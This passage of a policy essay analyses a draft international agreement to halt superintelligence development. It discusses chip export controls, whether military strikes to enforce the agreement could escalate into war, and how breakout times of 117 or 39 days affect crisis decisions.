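They also disagree with MIRI about chips. They think AI development is too widespread to have real choke points, and cite DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. DeepSeek is good evidence that one country's controls leak and that clever engineers can do a lot with limited hardware. It is weaker evidence against the MIRI plan, in which China would help enforce the controls instead of being their target.

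### Enforcement that could start a war

An attack on an AI project might lead to the war the agreement was supposed to prevent. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that great powers can usually deter large attacks on each other because the consequences are obvious. Sabotage and other limited attacks are more tempting because they seem to have milder consequences and are easier to deny. But a small conflict can grow into a large one. He advises governments not to try secret attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation.

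The drafters expect such attacks with or without a treaty. They reply that written rules make the threat clearer to a would-be defector and discourage states from using AI as an excuse for other wars. But the promise not to retaliate binds only members, and a state attacked for building superintelligence has probably left the agreement or never joined it.

Whether a breach could be stopped depends largely on which state defects. The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, and a coalition that included both the United States and China could probably carry out similar strikes on most countries. But neither could safely strike the other. If one of them defected, the other would have to rely on slower measures or on switches and licences installed in advance, and nobody has yet built any that both would trust.

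A short breakout time makes mistakes more likely. With 117 days, governments can ask for an explanation, send inspectors and try sanctions before anyone considers an attack. A government that suspects its rival and has only 39 days may not want to spend ten days checking whether its suspicion is correct.
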